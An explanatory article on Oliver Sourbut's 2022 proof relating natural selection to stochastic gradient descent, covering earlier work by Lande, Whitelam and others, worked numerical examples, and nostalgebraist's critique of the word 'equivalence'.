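# Oliver Sourbut on when stochastic gradient descent and natural selection are mathematically equivalent

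## Before 2022: the comparison between evolution and training, and the mathematics already known

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic method for training neural networks. A computer measures the network's error on some examples, works out which small change to the network's internal numbers would reduce that error fastest, makes the change, and repeats. Natural selection is the process by which heritable variants that help their carriers survive and reproduce become more common. In 2022 Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, published "Conditions for mathematical equivalence of Stochastic Gradient Descent and Natural Selection" on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what their designers intend. He claims that natural selection is a version of SGD under certain simplifying assumptions. His proof shows that random mutation followed by selection moves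 a genome, on average, in the direction in which fitness rises fastest.

The claim mattered because people who argue about the risks of AI often reason from what evolution did to humans. Selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet most people do not want as many descendants as possible, and many use contraception. SGD may fail in the same way, by producing a system that pursues some other goal that happened to score well in training. Researchers call the problem of preventing this inner alignment. Human evolution is also the main precedent for the "sharp left turn", the hypothesis that an AI's abilities will at some point generalise suddenly and widely while its alignment does not. Both arguments are stronger if evolution and training work alike, but a sceptic can object that SGD computes gradients while evolution relies on random mutation.

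That reply is weaker than it looks, and biologists and physicists had most of the mathematics to show why before Sourbut wrote.

### Computing a slope and trying changes

A very small network could have just two parameters, w and b, and predict a number y from a number x as w·x + b. Its four training examples lie on the line y = 2x + 1, so the right answers for x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 3, 5 and 7. If w and b both start at zero, every prediction is zero. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network is. If it is the average squared error, it starts at 21.

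The gradient of the loss consists of one slope for each parameter. Here the slope is −17 for w and −8 for b, so raising either parameter lowers the loss, and raising w has about twice the effect. Gradient descent moves each parameter against its slope, by the slope times a small constant called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, the step is +0.17 for w and +0.08 for b, and the loss falls to about 17.6. The computer then recalculates the slopes at the new values of w and b.

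Real training sets are too large to compute the exact gradient at every step, so SGD computes the gradient on a random sample of the examples, called a mini-batch. In the toy case, a mini-batch holding x = 1 and x = 3 gives slopes of −24 and −10, while one holding the other two examples gives −10 and −6. Neither pair equals the exact gradient of −17 and −8, but their average does. "Stochastic" usually means that the step is noisy because it depends on which examples are in the sample.

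Mutation and selection can also adjust the same two numbers, w and b. Here they form a genome whose fitness, f, is minus the loss. Each round adds a small random number to each parameter and compares the mutant's fitness with its parent's. Suppose the first mutation adds 0.05 to w and subtracts 0.12 from b. The loss rises to 21.1, so selection rejects the mutant. The next mutation adds 0.10 to w and subtracts 0.05 from b. The loss falls to 19.7, so selection keeps the mutant, even though b has moved away from its best value. Each round requires two fitness scores and no derivatives.

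Mutation and selection together follow the fitness slope on average, although no step calculates it. A mutation that points up the slope survives more often than one in the opposite direction, so over many rounds the changes add up to uphill movement. Mutations across the slope make little difference to fitness, so if mutation favours no direction, steps to the left and right cancel out.

### Lande's equation

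Biologists have had a gradient in their equations since the 1970s. Those equations start from a rule that livestock breeders use, which Rogers (2023) derives briefly in *Response to Natural Selection on a Quantitative Character*. Suppose a farmer breeds only from the cows with the highest milk yield, and these average 10 units more than the herd. Their offspring will usually exceed the herd's old average by less than 10 units, because only part of the variation between cows passes reliably from parent to calf. If that fraction, called the heritability, is 0.3, the gain is 3 units.

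In the wild, fitness varies continuously with the trait instead of depending on a farmer's cut-off. Rogers shows that the breeder's 10 units are then replaced by the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, which is an individual's fitness divided by the population's average. Substituting this covariance into the breeder's rule and cancelling a term shows that the average trait changes over one generation by the heritable variance of the trait times the slope of relative fitness on the trait.

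The geneticist Russell Lande gave the general form for many traits at once:

Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄

Here z̄ is the list of average traits in the population, W̄ is the population's mean fitness, and G is a table of the traits' heritable variances and covariances. The term ∇ ln W̄ is the gradient of the logarithm of mean fitness, which points in the direction of steepest ascent (Kopp and Matuszewski 2013, *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*). Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls the equation "literally gradient ascent".

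That is right about the form, but G can do more than the learning rate did in the toy network. The learning rate multiplied every slope by the same number, whereas G can also change the step's direction. Suppose selection favours longer legs but does not act directly on arm length, so the gradient is (1, 0), and each trait has a heritable variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.8. The response is (1, 0.8), so arms lengthen almost as fast as legs. Kopp and Matuszewski describe the general effect as a bias towards the combinations of traits in which the population has most genetic variation. The population moves straight up the slope only when G is the same in all directions.

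Lande's equation differs from training a network in other ways too. It describes the average of a whole population, with traits that depend on many genes and follow a bell curve, and it relies on variation already in the population. *Adaptive landscapes, genetic distance and the evolution of quantitative characters* sets out a similar equation for gene frequencies, which holds provided that a variant's fitness does not depend on how common it is. Lande's equation has a mixed record at forecasting. *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* (2023) notes that heritable traits under selection often fail to change, or change the wrong way, because they are correlated with traits that nobody measured. A gradient over a partial list of traits can therefore mislead, though this does not refute the mathematics.

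An appendix to *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (Otwinowski and LaMont, 2019) contains a model much closer to Sourbut's. All members of a population have the same traits until one mutant appears, which either spreads to every member, an outcome biologists call fixation, or dies out. The chance of fixation is 2s if the mutant is fitter by a small amount s, and zero if it is no fitter. For mutations drawn from a bell curve with covariance Σ, the average change per mutation is Σ∇f, where f is fitness. The factor of 2 cancels because only the half of mutations that increase fitness can reach fixation. If mutation is equally likely in every direction, Σ only scales the gradient, so the population moves on average exactly along the gradient of fitness. This result, for one particular selection rule, matches the conclusion Sourbut reached three years later.

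### Mutating the weights of a neural network

In computing, Yin, Rudolph and Schwefel had already made what they described as a first attempt to connect evolutionary algorithms with stochastic approximation, the family of noisy step-by-step methods that includes SGD. The closest predecessor of the 2022 post, however, is *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2021). It studies one of the simplest kinds of neuroevolution, the training of neural networks by mutation and selection.

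The algorithm starts with a single network and a loss U. In each round, a computer mutates the network by adding an independent random number to every parameter. The numbers are drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ². The mutated network replaces the old one if the loss does not rise, and with probability e^(−βΔU) if the loss rises by ΔU. Physicists call this the Metropolis rule. The constant β sets how strict the selection is, from accepting many harmful mutations when β is low to accepting none when β is infinite.

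The derivation is easiest to follow by asking what would happen if every mutation survived. The average movement would be zero, since each change is as likely as its opposite. Any average movement must therefore come from the rejections. For small mutations the change in loss is just the slope times the step, and the chance of rejecting a harmful mutation is about β times the rise in loss. So rejection removes uphill movement in proportion to how steep it is. Summed over the uphill half of all mutations, this leaves an average step of

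−(βσ²/2) ∇U

which is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

In the toy network, with σ = 0.01 and β = 1, the average step is 0.00085 for w and 0.0004 for b, while a typical mutation moves each by about 0.01. It takes about 200 mutations to move as far as the single gradient step above, and by then random wandering has shifted each parameter by around 0.14, as much as the progress itself. Smaller mutations do not help, because they slow the progress as well as the wandering. At a fixed β, the average over many runs follows the gradient closely, but any one run can stray far from it.

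Things change when β is infinite and only mutations that do not raise the loss survive. The average step becomes

−(σ/√(2π)) ∇U/|∇U|

with the gradient divided by its own length. The direction is still that of steepest descent, but the step is about 0.4σ long whether the slope is steep or gentle, because selection now responds only to whether the loss went up or down. Whitelam and colleagues identify this with "clipped" gradient descent, a variant that machine-learning engineers already used. In this regime the noise does fade as mutations shrink, and a single run comes to follow the gradient path.

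These results are exact only for vanishingly small mutations, so the team ran simulations to test how closely they hold for mutations of finite size. They first trained a network with 90 parameters to reproduce one cycle of a sine wave, allowing no mutation that raised the loss and making ten mutations for each step of gradient descent. Individual runs scattered around the gradient-descent path, but the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to it, with some discrepancy in the largest parameters. A deeper network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters gave similar results, and the average of 100 runs was, in the paper's words, "essentially identical" to the network that gradient descent produced.

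The match was rougher at a finite β of 1,000, on a network with 256 hidden units. Single runs bore little resemblance to gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs followed it except for a visible gap during the first rapid fall in the loss. The gap narrowed when the team made the mutations smaller. With large enough mutations the correspondence fails, and averaging over more runs does not restore it. The network may still learn in a different way, until mutations become so large that it learns nothing in any practical amount of time. No formula gives the safe mutation size in advance. Whitelam and colleagues suggest shrinking the mutations until the results, on a suitably adjusted timescale, stop changing.

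These are small networks on an easy problem, but the derivation does not depend on the network's design, so the simulations mainly show that "small" mutations need not be infinitesimal. The set-up is a more serious limitation. The loss is a fixed function of the parameters, computed in the sine-wave task from all 1,000 data points at every round, so there are no mini-batches and all the noise comes from the mutations. Whitelam and colleagues therefore write of "noisy gradient descent" and do not claim to have reproduced SGD in the mini-batch sense. They also say that neuroevolution with interacting populations, or with mutations to the network's structure, does not reduce to simple gradient descent.

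Grimmer accepts the mathematics but finds the result "scientifically inert for the evolutionary biologist", because the Metropolis rule and its temperature come from statistical physics, not population genetics. This seems fair as a point about biology, but it is a weaker objection to the comparison between two ways of searching, because Otwinowski and LaMont reach the same average direction with a fixation probability that population geneticists do use.

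Sourbut came across the Whitelam paper while writing up his own proof. He skimmed it and judged its conclusion similar to his but less general. He was right about the selection rule, since his proof covers any rule under which a fitter mutant is at least as likely to win, and it does not need mutations to follow a bell curve. But Whitelam and colleagues also worked out the learning rate and the size of the noise, and Sourbut later said he had paid little attention to either.

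## The 2022 post: the proof and its assumptions

In Sourbut's basic model, a single organism splits into a perfect clone and a copy with a random mutation. The two compete, and the winner becomes the next parent. Winning can mean outliving the rival, outbreeding it or using resources more efficiently, because all that matters in the model is which one leaves descendants. Sourbut calls the process "annealing-style", after simulated annealing, a standard computing method that also tries random changes and keeps each one with a probability that depends on a score.

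The proof rests on six assumptions:

1. Each genome has a fixed fitness score, f, which does not depend on the time, the place or the other organisms present.
2. A genome is a list of numbers that can vary continuously, and the length of the list never changes.
3. A mutation is equally likely to point in any direction.
4. Mutations are vanishingly small.
5. The population is never larger than two.
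6. Each organism has one parent, so genes from different lineages never mix.

Sourbut writes that none of these is wholly true of real natural selection.

The model also needs a selection function, P_s, which gives the mutant's chance of beating the clone for any difference in their fitness. Sourbut requires only that a bigger advantage never lowers this chance. He suggests an S-shaped logistic curve, the kind used to convert the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings into the probability that one beats the other, but the proof does not depend on that choice.

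### From random mutations to the gradient

Let x be the parent's genome and δ the mutation, so that the mutant's genome is x + δ. The clone may win several contests before any mutant does. Those contests leave the genome unchanged, so Sourbut skips them and defines a step as the first mutation whose carrier wins. To become the next step, a mutation must first arise and then win. The probability density of the step δ is therefore

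α · P_m(δ) · P_s(f(x + δ) − f(x))

where P_m is the mutation distribution and α is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The post's own notation contains two typos here, which a commenter caught and Sourbut acknowledged. One of them matters for understanding the proof, because it makes P_m the distribution of the steps. P_m describes mutations as they arise, before selection has removed any.

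In the small-mutation limit, the fitness difference f(x + δ) − f(x) becomes δ·∇f, because a smooth landscape is nearly a tilted plane over a short enough distance. This product is the length of the mutation times the steepness of the slope times the cosine of the angle between the mutation and the gradient. Among mutations of a given length, one that points straight up the gradient gains the most fitness, and one at right angles to it gains none.

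The rest of the proof makes the cancellation in the toy network exact. Every mutation has a mirror image on the other side of the gradient that is equally likely to arise. The two are also equally likely to win, because only the uphill part of a mutation affects fitness, so their sideways parts average to zero. A mutation and its opposite are equally likely to arise too, but the one that points uphill wins more often. The average step therefore points exactly along ∇f.

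That last step needs slightly more than Sourbut's stated condition, which is that a fitness advantage never lowers a mutant's chance of winning. A flat P_s, under which every mutant wins half the time whatever its fitness, meets that condition, yet the genome then wanders with no average direction. P_s has to rise at zero, where the two rivals are almost equally fit. If advantages below some threshold had no effect on selection, sufficiently small mutations would always fall below it. The logistic curve does rise at zero, so the problem is only in how the condition is worded.

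The theorem determines the direction of the average step but not its length. Sourbut notes that the length depends on the slope's steepness in a way set by P_m and P_s, which he calls a gradient-dependent learning rate. With a smooth P_s, the average step is proportional to the gradient when mutations are small. With all-or-nothing selection, the average step has the same length on any slope, as Whitelam and colleagues had already found.

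### A worked example

The post contains no numbers, so the following calculation is an illustration and not Sourbut's own. Suppose P_s is logistic. Two equally fit rivals then win half the time each, and a small advantage u raises the mutant's chance to about 1/2 + u/4. Let the mutation in each coordinate have mean zero and variance σ². The density of a step becomes P_m(δ) · (1 + δ·∇f/2). When δ is averaged over this density, the 1 contributes nothing and the other term leaves

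mean step = (σ²/2) ∇f

If the gradient is (3, 4) and σ is 0.01, the mean step is (0.00015, 0.0002), while a typical step moves each coordinate by about 0.01 at random. The effect of selection becomes clear only over many steps, because progress grows in proportion to the number of steps, while random wandering grows with the square root of that number. Along the gradient, the two are equal, at 0.4, after about 1,600 steps. Since the clone wins about half of the contests, 1,600 steps take around 3,200 mutants.

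With smaller mutations, progress takes more steps to match the noise. When σ is 0.001, it takes 160,000 steps, though the distance at which they match is still 0.4. If the slope has not changed, fitness has by then risen by an average of 2 points, a lead that wins 88% of contests on the logistic curve. Chance therefore dominates until the genome has improved by about enough to reliably beat its starting version in a single contest.

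### The cost of many dimensions

The example has two coordinates, but large neural networks have billions. In N dimensions, the typical total length of a mutation is σ√N. If that length stays the same while N grows, σ² must shrink in proportion to 1/N, and so does the average progress per step on a slope of given steepness. This happens because a random direction in a space of many dimensions is almost at right angles to any particular direction, so nearly all of the mutation is perpendicular to the gradient. Keeping σ the same would avoid this slowdown, but mutations would get longer as N grew, and on a curved landscape they would soon land too far away for the local slope to predict the result.

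Backpropagation, the method that computes gradients in neural networks, obtains all N slopes at once, using roughly as much computation as running the network a few times. Two procedures can therefore move in the same direction on average but differ enormously in speed.

How much slower selection is than gradient descent depends on the landscape. In *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, Whitelam (2026) argues that the 1/N rule is too pessimistic for neural networks. He compares all-or-nothing selection, using the best mutation size, with gradient descent, using a learning rate suited to the sharpest curvature. Selection is slower by a factor of 2π times the landscape's "effective rank", which is the sum of its curvatures in all directions divided by the largest of them. If the landscape curves equally in every direction, the effective rank is N and the 1/N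 rule holds. If a few directions curve sharply and the rest are nearly flat, the effective rank can be far smaller than N. The slowdown is then smaller too, because sideways movement in a flat direction does little harm, so mutations can be larger.

Measurements on neural networks suggest that the kth largest curvature is proportional to 1/k^a, where a is between about 0.8 and 1.3. For a million parameters, Whitelam's formula then gives a slowdown of roughly 25 to 500 times, compared with about six million times if all the curvatures were equal. His simulations agree with the formula, but they use artificial bowl-shaped landscapes built to satisfy its assumptions. Real losses can curve downwards in some directions, so he presents the application to neural networks as a plausible scaling argument, not a proof.

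### From one organism to a population

One commenter was surprised that the parent in Sourbut's setup has only one mutant offspring, and would have tried many mutations at once and selected sharply among them. Whitelam's paper covers that case. The parent produces M mutants, and the fittest replaces it unless the parent is fitter. The average step still follows the gradient, but the benefit of adding more offspring diminishes quickly. By Whitelam's formula, 100 mutants give about six times as much progress per generation as one, but require 100 times as many fitness tests.

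Natural populations do not start from a single parent in each generation, so Sourbut offers two ways to extend the proof to them. The simpler one assumes that mutations are rare enough to arise one at a time, as in Otwinowski and LaMont's model. P_s then becomes the probability of fixation, and the rest of the proof stays the same.

This probability does rise at zero, as the proof requires. In an asexual population of 1,000, a mutation with no effect on fitness has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fixation, because each individual is equally likely to become the ancestor of all later ones. By the geneticist Motoo Kimura's standard 1962 formula, a fitness advantage of 0.1% raises the chance to about 2.3 in 1,000, and a disadvantage of 0.1% lowers it to about 0.3 in 1,000. A fitness difference that would barely affect one contest between two organisms therefore has a large effect on a mutation's chance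 of fixation in a big population.

Probability theorists had treated this case rigorously long before Sourbut's post. Champagnat and Lambert (2007), in *Evolution of discrete populations and the canonical diffusion of adaptive dynamics*, start from individual births and deaths in an asexual population whose size fluctuates. They first make mutations rare, so that the population jumps from one uniform type to the next, and then make them small. The jumps merge into a random walk whose average direction is the gradient of the fixation probability, multiplied by the covariance matrix of the mutations. They assume that mutations average to zero and that the fixation probability varies smoothly with the mutant's traits. Their theorem is in some respects more general than Sourbut's, because it does not require mutation to be the same in all directions or the fitness score to be independent of the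 current population.

Sourbut's other extension allows many mutations to be "in flight" at once, meaning they have neither reached fixation nor died out. In an asexual population, these mutations can compete. If one lineage acquires better eyesight and another stronger legs, no descendant can inherit both, and one improvement may drive out the other. Sex or direct gene transfer between organisms removes this conflict because a later organism can carry both mutations.

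Here Sourbut tracks only the settled part of the genome, which is the original genome plus every mutation that has reached fixation so far. Over any stretch of time, some new mutations join it. Each arose from the same symmetric distribution and was more likely to reach fixation the more it improved fitness, so each mutation points along the gradient on average, and so does their sum.

This argument drops the limits on population size and gene mixing but adds the assumption that every part of the population eventually mixes with every other. That excludes speciation, in which one population splits into groups that no longer interbreed. The argument also depends more heavily on two of the original assumptions. Mutations must be so small that one that has neither reached fixation nor died out does not alter the value of another. Fitness must also be fixed, since otherwise two variants can coexist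 indefinitely without either reaching fixation. The classic example is the sex ratio, where the rarer sex has the advantage, so neither takes over.

Sourbut gives this as a sketch, not a full proof, but later said he had learned most from it. Gene mixing may not be the only way to handle many mutations at once. Champagnat and Hass (2023), in *Convergence of population processes with small and frequent mutations*, prove that a large asexual population with frequent mutations also follows a fitness gradient, but only if the mutations are small, though not too small, relative to the size of the population.

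### Relaxing the assumptions

DNA is a sequence of discrete letters, so a genome has no true gradient, only differences in fitness between neighbouring sequences. Sourbut thinks these differences can still serve as an approximate gradient. Grimmer defends continuous models by arguing that evolution can happen in any medium with inheritance, variation and selection, including the continuous weights of a neural network, and that the mathematics of quantitative genetics has always been continuous. The second argument is more useful for biology, because a trait such as height depends on so many genes that it can shift almost smoothly, even though each gene changes in jumps. But if x is a list of traits instead of a genome, the assumption that mutation has no preferred direction becomes harder to defend, because one gene often affects several traits together.

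Sourbut expects real mutations to break that symmetry in any case, and says that natural selection then performs a biased form of SGD. In the numerical example, if the first coordinate has four times the mutational variance of the second, the average step for a gradient of (3, 4) points along (3, 1). The genome still moves uphill, but in a different direction, much as the covariances in Lande's equation redirect a population.

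The problem is worse if mutations do not average to zero. If they lower the second coordinate by an average of 0.0002, which is 2% of a typical mutation, they cancel all of selection's average progress in that coordinate. Sourbut compares this bias to regularisation, which engineers use to steer a network towards, for instance, smaller weights. The effect is similar, but mutational bias, unlike regularisation, is not chosen because it helps.

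Mutations of finite size replace the exact slope with an estimate from two nearby points. According to Whitelam's analysis, the match with gradient descent can fail once the slope is no longer large compared with the mutation size times the sharpest curvature. This happens near a peak, where the slope is almost zero and a mutation can easily overshoot. In his simulations of a network with 241 parameters, the average run followed gradient descent until about that point and then diverged from it.

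Finite mutations also link the learning rate to the amount of random movement, whereas an engineer using SGD can choose the learning rate and mini-batch size separately. In the logistic example, where σ is the mutation size, the learning rate is σ²/2 and the random movement is σ, so halving σ quarters the learning rate and halves the random movement. The strength of selection also affects the learning rate. Sourbut left the size of these effects to further work.

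Of the post's assumptions, fixed fitness is the one whose failure matters most, but it can hold in the laboratory. One commenter who works on SELEX, a method that breeds short strands of DNA or RNA to bind to a chosen molecule, said that the post's assumptions come very close to reality there. Fixed fitness is plausible in SELEX because the target molecule does not change, although the strands still consist of discrete letters.

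In the wild, an organism's fitness depends on its predators, prey, parasites and rivals, all of which also evolve. Sourbut thinks natural selection then resembles SGD locally, but over longer periods is more like self-play combined with population-based training. In self-play, a program learns a game by playing copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Pareschi (2026) describes population-based methods as combining fast optimisation within each model with slower adaptation across a population of models.

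The local half of this view has mathematical support. *A rigorous model study of the adaptative dynamics of Mendelian diploids* (2011) derives an equation for organisms that carry two copies of each gene and whose fitness depends on the current population. When mutational steps are small, the trait always moves uphill on the current fitness landscape. It ends up close to a point where the slope is zero, and near some of these points the population can split into coexisting types.

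But a population can move uphill at every moment without making progress in the long run. Suppose it has three strategies that beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. When most individuals play scissors, rock spreads, then paper, then scissors again. Each change is an improvement when it happens, yet the population returns to where it began. Gradient ascent on a fixed f cannot do this, because f would have to keep rising and still return to its starting value. Sourbut suggests that an equivalence might still hold for gradients over the population's whole mixture of strategies, but he does not work it out.

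## 2023 to 2026: is it an equivalence?

The assumptions in the 2022 post limit how much of real evolution the proof covers. nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, argued that even where every assumption holds, the process Sourbut describes is not SGD. The dispute grew out of a discussion under *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, which the AI safety researcher Nate Soares posted on 25 October 2023 under the username So8res. Sourbut told another commenter there that mutation and selection are "actually equivalent" to a small approximate gradient step. After reading the proof, nostalgebraist doubted that anyone could say more than that both processes "do local optimization and involve randomness", and explained why in a long comment under Sourbut's post.

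Much depends on what "equivalence" means. For nostalgebraist, a proof of equivalence shows that two things are exactly the same under the right conditions, so that anyone can carry a conclusion from one to the other without checking the details. Sourbut gave grounds for that reading when he concluded in his post that selection in his model "really is nothing but an implementation of unbiased stochastic gradient descent". He also calls the result "an equivalence proof under certain conditions" in *All of Oliver Sourbut's Comments + Replies*, the Alignment Forum's collection of his remarks.

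Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and has worked with Sourbut, read the word just as strongly. She summarised the post as giving conditions under which "the same inputs will lead to the same outputs under both algorithms". That is false even in Sourbut's simplest model. From a given starting point, gradient descent on the toy network always takes the same step, whereas mutation and selection take a different one on each run.

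### Noise from data and noise from mutation

Mini-batch SGD is random because it samples training examples, while the randomness in Sourbut's model comes from mutation and the luck of each contest. To show that this difference matters, nostalgebraist imagined two parameters whose average gradients are zero, but whose gradients on individual examples rise and fall together. The same is true of their gradients on every mini-batch, so whenever SGD raises one parameter it raises the other. In Sourbut's model, a mutation that raises both is no more likely than one that raises the first and lowers the second. Selection responds only to the average gradient, which is zero, so it favours neither mutation and the parameters' movements are uncorrelated.

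Sourbut liked the example and accepted that SGD can behave this way, but replied that a more detailed model of selection would too. Fitness could be an average over many environments, with each contest taking place in one of them, much as each mini-batch is a sample of the data. Neither calculated whether this works, but a small example shows that the answer depends on how many mutations share an environment.

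For example, an animal might have two heritable traits, fur length and body fat, and face two equally common kinds of winter. In a cold winter, fitness rises by 2 for each extra unit of either trait, and in a mild winter it falls by 2, so both slopes average zero over all winters. SGD with a learning rate of 0.01 and a mini-batch of one winter raises both traits by 0.02 for a cold winter and lowers both by 0.02 for a mild one, so the changes in the two traits have a correlation of 1.

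Suppose selection now follows the logistic curve, with one contest per winter. A mutant with 0.01 more of both traits wins about 51% of its contests in cold winters and 49% in mild ones, or 50% overall. A mutant with 0.01 more fur and 0.01 less fat wins 50% in either kind of winter. Both mutants succeed equally often, so the correlation is still zero. The same is true under any rule that gives neither rival a built-in advantage, because a mutant's results in cold and mild winters cancel out.

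A correlation appears when several mutants win in the same winter, because the weather then pushes all of them the same way. If K mutants win in each winter, the correlation between the total changes in the two traits is about

(K − 1)σ² / (1 + (K − 1)σ²)

where σ is the typical size of a mutation in each trait. With σ = 0.01, this is 0.0001 for two winning mutants and about 0.01 for a hundred. It reaches one half only after about 10,000. In the small-mutation limit, on which the proof relies, it vanishes for any fixed K.

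Stricter selection gives a higher correlation. If the fitter rival always wins, two winning mutants per winter give a correlation of about 0.24 and ten give about 0.74, however small the mutations are. But strict selection can get the average direction wrong. If fitness rises by 9 per unit of fur in one harsh winter out of ten and falls by 1 in the other nine, the average slope is zero, so SGD has no average tendency. Strict selection responds only to the sign of the slope, so fur shrinks in nine winters out of ten. With a fixed number of small mutations per environment, smooth selection keeps the right average but loses the correlation.

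Sourbut also pointed out that geneticists find many correlated changes. But the correlated changes in Lande's equation come from shared genetic variation, while those in SGD come from the training examples.

The amount of noise also differs. At w = 2 and b = 1, the toy network fits all four examples perfectly, so every mini-batch has a gradient of zero and SGD stops. Under the logistic rule, small mutations would still win almost half of their contests there, so the parameters would keep changing at random.

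In the exchange, Sourbut acknowledged that he had not shown the noise to be equivalent. He half expected that someone could do so with some stretching, but thought the detail unimportant. It matters to people who study training. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (2023), write that SGD benefits from batch noise, which helps the network to generalise and to settle where the loss is low enough for the whole dataset. So nostalgebraist is right about the noise, and Sourbut's proposed repair works only in special cases.

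### Step length

Plain SGD has a constant learning rate, but Sourbut lets the learning rate depend on the gradient. This difference was enough for nostalgebraist to reject the word "equivalence", at least until someone worked out when the learning rate would be constant.

Any smooth P_s that rises at zero will do. The earlier logistic result is one case of a general formula for small mutations:

mean step = σ² · (P_s′(0) / P_s(0)) · ∇f

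Here P_s(0) is a mutant's chance of beating an equally fit rival, and P_s′(0) is the rate at which that chance rises with a fitness advantage. Neither depends on the gradient, so the learning rate is constant. The formula becomes less accurate as mutations get larger. On the logistic curve, when a typical mutation along the gradient changes fitness by one point, enough to win 73% of contests, the true learning rate is about 17% lower than the formula gives.

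The objection does hold for rules that are not smooth, such as all-or-nothing selection. In general, such a model is not ordinary gradient ascent on some other function built from f and P_s, as nostalgebraist suggested it might be. All-or-nothing selection rescales every gradient to the same length, and on an oval hill the resulting vectors are not the gradient of any function. The average movement still follows the same path up the hill as gradient ascent, but at a different pace.

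Sourbut replied that engineers alter step lengths all the time. Adam, a popular variant of SGD, adjusts each parameter's step according to its gradients so far. He doubted that the choice between SGD and Adam affects the conclusions people want to draw from evolution. nostalgebraist answered that this depends on the conclusions, and that Adam often trains networks much faster and finds solutions with different characteristics. Engineers keep inventing such variants, nostalgebraist argued, because the differences matter. This is a good argument against treating optimisers as interchangeable, but step length is a weak reason to reject Sourbut's result, since any smooth selection rule that rises at zero removes the problem.

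### Whether any local search would qualify

Sourbut stressed that he had not built the gradient into his model. He required only that fitter mutants do better, and the gradient "comes out of the maths". According to nostalgebraist, this was inevitable because mutation is the same in all directions and the effect of a tiny mutation on fitness depends only on the slope of the landscape. The gradient is then the only thing that distinguishes one direction from another, so the average step has to lie along it. By that standard, almost any search method that did not calculate the landscape's curvature would be equivalent to gradient descent.

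Bacteria would qualify too. *E. coli* swims fairly straight, tumbles into a random new direction and swims on. It tumbles less often while the food concentration is rising, so on average it drifts up the food gradient. Few people would conclude that its search for food shares the particular strengths and weaknesses of neural network training.

This criticism is right that the proof needs very little. Symmetry implies that the average step points up the gradient, points down it or is zero, and the advantage of fitter mutants makes it point up. Still, the proof shows why it is wrong to say that evolution cannot follow a gradient because it never computes one. The theorem cannot do much more than that, because it does not distinguish selection from other local searches, so it gives no reason to expect selection to share any feature of SGD that those searches lack.

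The small-mutation limit also hides a difference that nostalgebraist mentioned in passing. An SGD step depends only on the slope at the starting point, however long the step is, whereas a mutant's success depends on the fitness at the point where it lands. If a narrow dip in fitness separates a genome from a fitter one, a mutation large enough to cross the dip can succeed even though the local slope points the other way. Engineers use SGD with steps far from infinitesimal because these work well up to a certain size, and a theorem about vanishing steps does not explain why.

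### Populations that split, and the meaning of "fitness"

Sourbut's extension to many mutations spreading at once did not persuade nostalgebraist, who found the verbal sketch hard to follow and doubted its central assumption. A population spread over the landscape of a large neural network would soon break up, "something like dye spreading in water". At a mountain pass with higher ground to the left and right, some members would climb one way and some the other, and the two groups would move apart. SGD has only one set of parameters and has to go one way, so the population would resemble many training runs instead of one.

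Sourbut replied that he had ruled out speciation by assumption, and that speciation is one way evolution plainly differs from gradient descent. He thought this irrelevant to the analogy, while nostalgebraist thought it made the model irrelevant to neural networks. The objection shows how much the more realistic version depends on the mixing assumption, but it does not affect the version with one mutation at a time, where the whole population moves together.

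They also disagreed about whether to call f a "fitness function". Biologists usually define fitness as an expected number of descendants, or as the expected change in a variant's share of the population. Sourbut's f is neither, so nostalgebraist thought the name made the theorem sound more biological than it is. Sourbut answered that in Darwin's day fitness meant how well an organism suits its surroundings, and that biologists only later redefined it as a count of offspring.

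The logistic curve can connect f to descendants, although the history does not. Suppose each rival leaves many offspring and one of all their offspring, drawn at random, becomes the next parent. If the mutant leaves 1.1 times as many as the clone, the next parent will be one of the mutant's offspring with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 52%. This is exactly the logistic rule, with f equal to the logarithm of the number of offspring. Read this way, Sourbut's model climbs the gradient of log fitness, much as a population does in Lande's equation. Other selection functions may have no such reading, so the objection still applies to the general theorem.

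### What Sourbut concedes

Sourbut later reviewed his own post. He called nostalgebraist's comment the most attentive criticism the post had received, though he thought it overlooked caveats that were already there. He still endorsed the proof but described the result more narrowly, writing that his models are equivalent to something within the broad class of "stochastic gradient methods". He said that using "SGD" without qualification "might be a bit misleading", since many people use the name for one specific method.

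Sourbut's model is a stochastic gradient method if that term covers any procedure whose random steps average out to a positive multiple of the gradient, provided that P_s is smooth and rises at zero. It is not mini-batch SGD for any choice of P_s, because f is fixed in his original set-up and there are no training examples to produce the noise.

### Later proofs

Kucharavy and colleagues came closer to mini-batch SGD by changing the selection scheme. Their algorithm tests many mutants on one shared mini-batch and keeps the best. As the number of mutants grows, the best mutant's step converges to the step SGD would take on that mini-batch. In a cold winter, for example, the best of many animals has both more fur and more fat, which is the correlation missing from Sourbut's model.

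The length of the step is an assumption here, because comparing mutants finds only the direction of the mini-batch's gradient. Using the same step length for every mini-batch would bring back the problem of the harsh winter, where frequent small slopes outweigh a rare large one.

The limit is also hard to reach for large networks. In 1,000 dimensions, it takes more than 10⁶⁰ random mutants before one is likely to point within 60 degrees of the gradient. A mutant can improve the network without pointing that close to the gradient, so the algorithm may still be useful, but its individual steps will then not look much like SGD's. The scheme is also only partly realistic as a model of nature. A whole generation often faces the same conditions, such as a hard winter, but copies of its single best mutant do not then replace everyone else.

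The evolutionary theorist Steven Frank (2025) takes a more general approach in *The Price equation reveals a universal force–metric–bias law of algorithmic learning and natural selection*. The Price equation splits the change in a population's average trait into one part due to differences in reproduction and another due to differences between parents and their offspring. From it Frank derives a common form for learning and selection:

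change in parameters = metric × force + bias + noise

The force is the slope of performance. The metric rescales and redirects it, as G does in Lande's equation, and the bias covers effects such as momentum, the tendency of some optimisers to keep moving in the same direction. Natural selection, SGD and Adam all fit this form.

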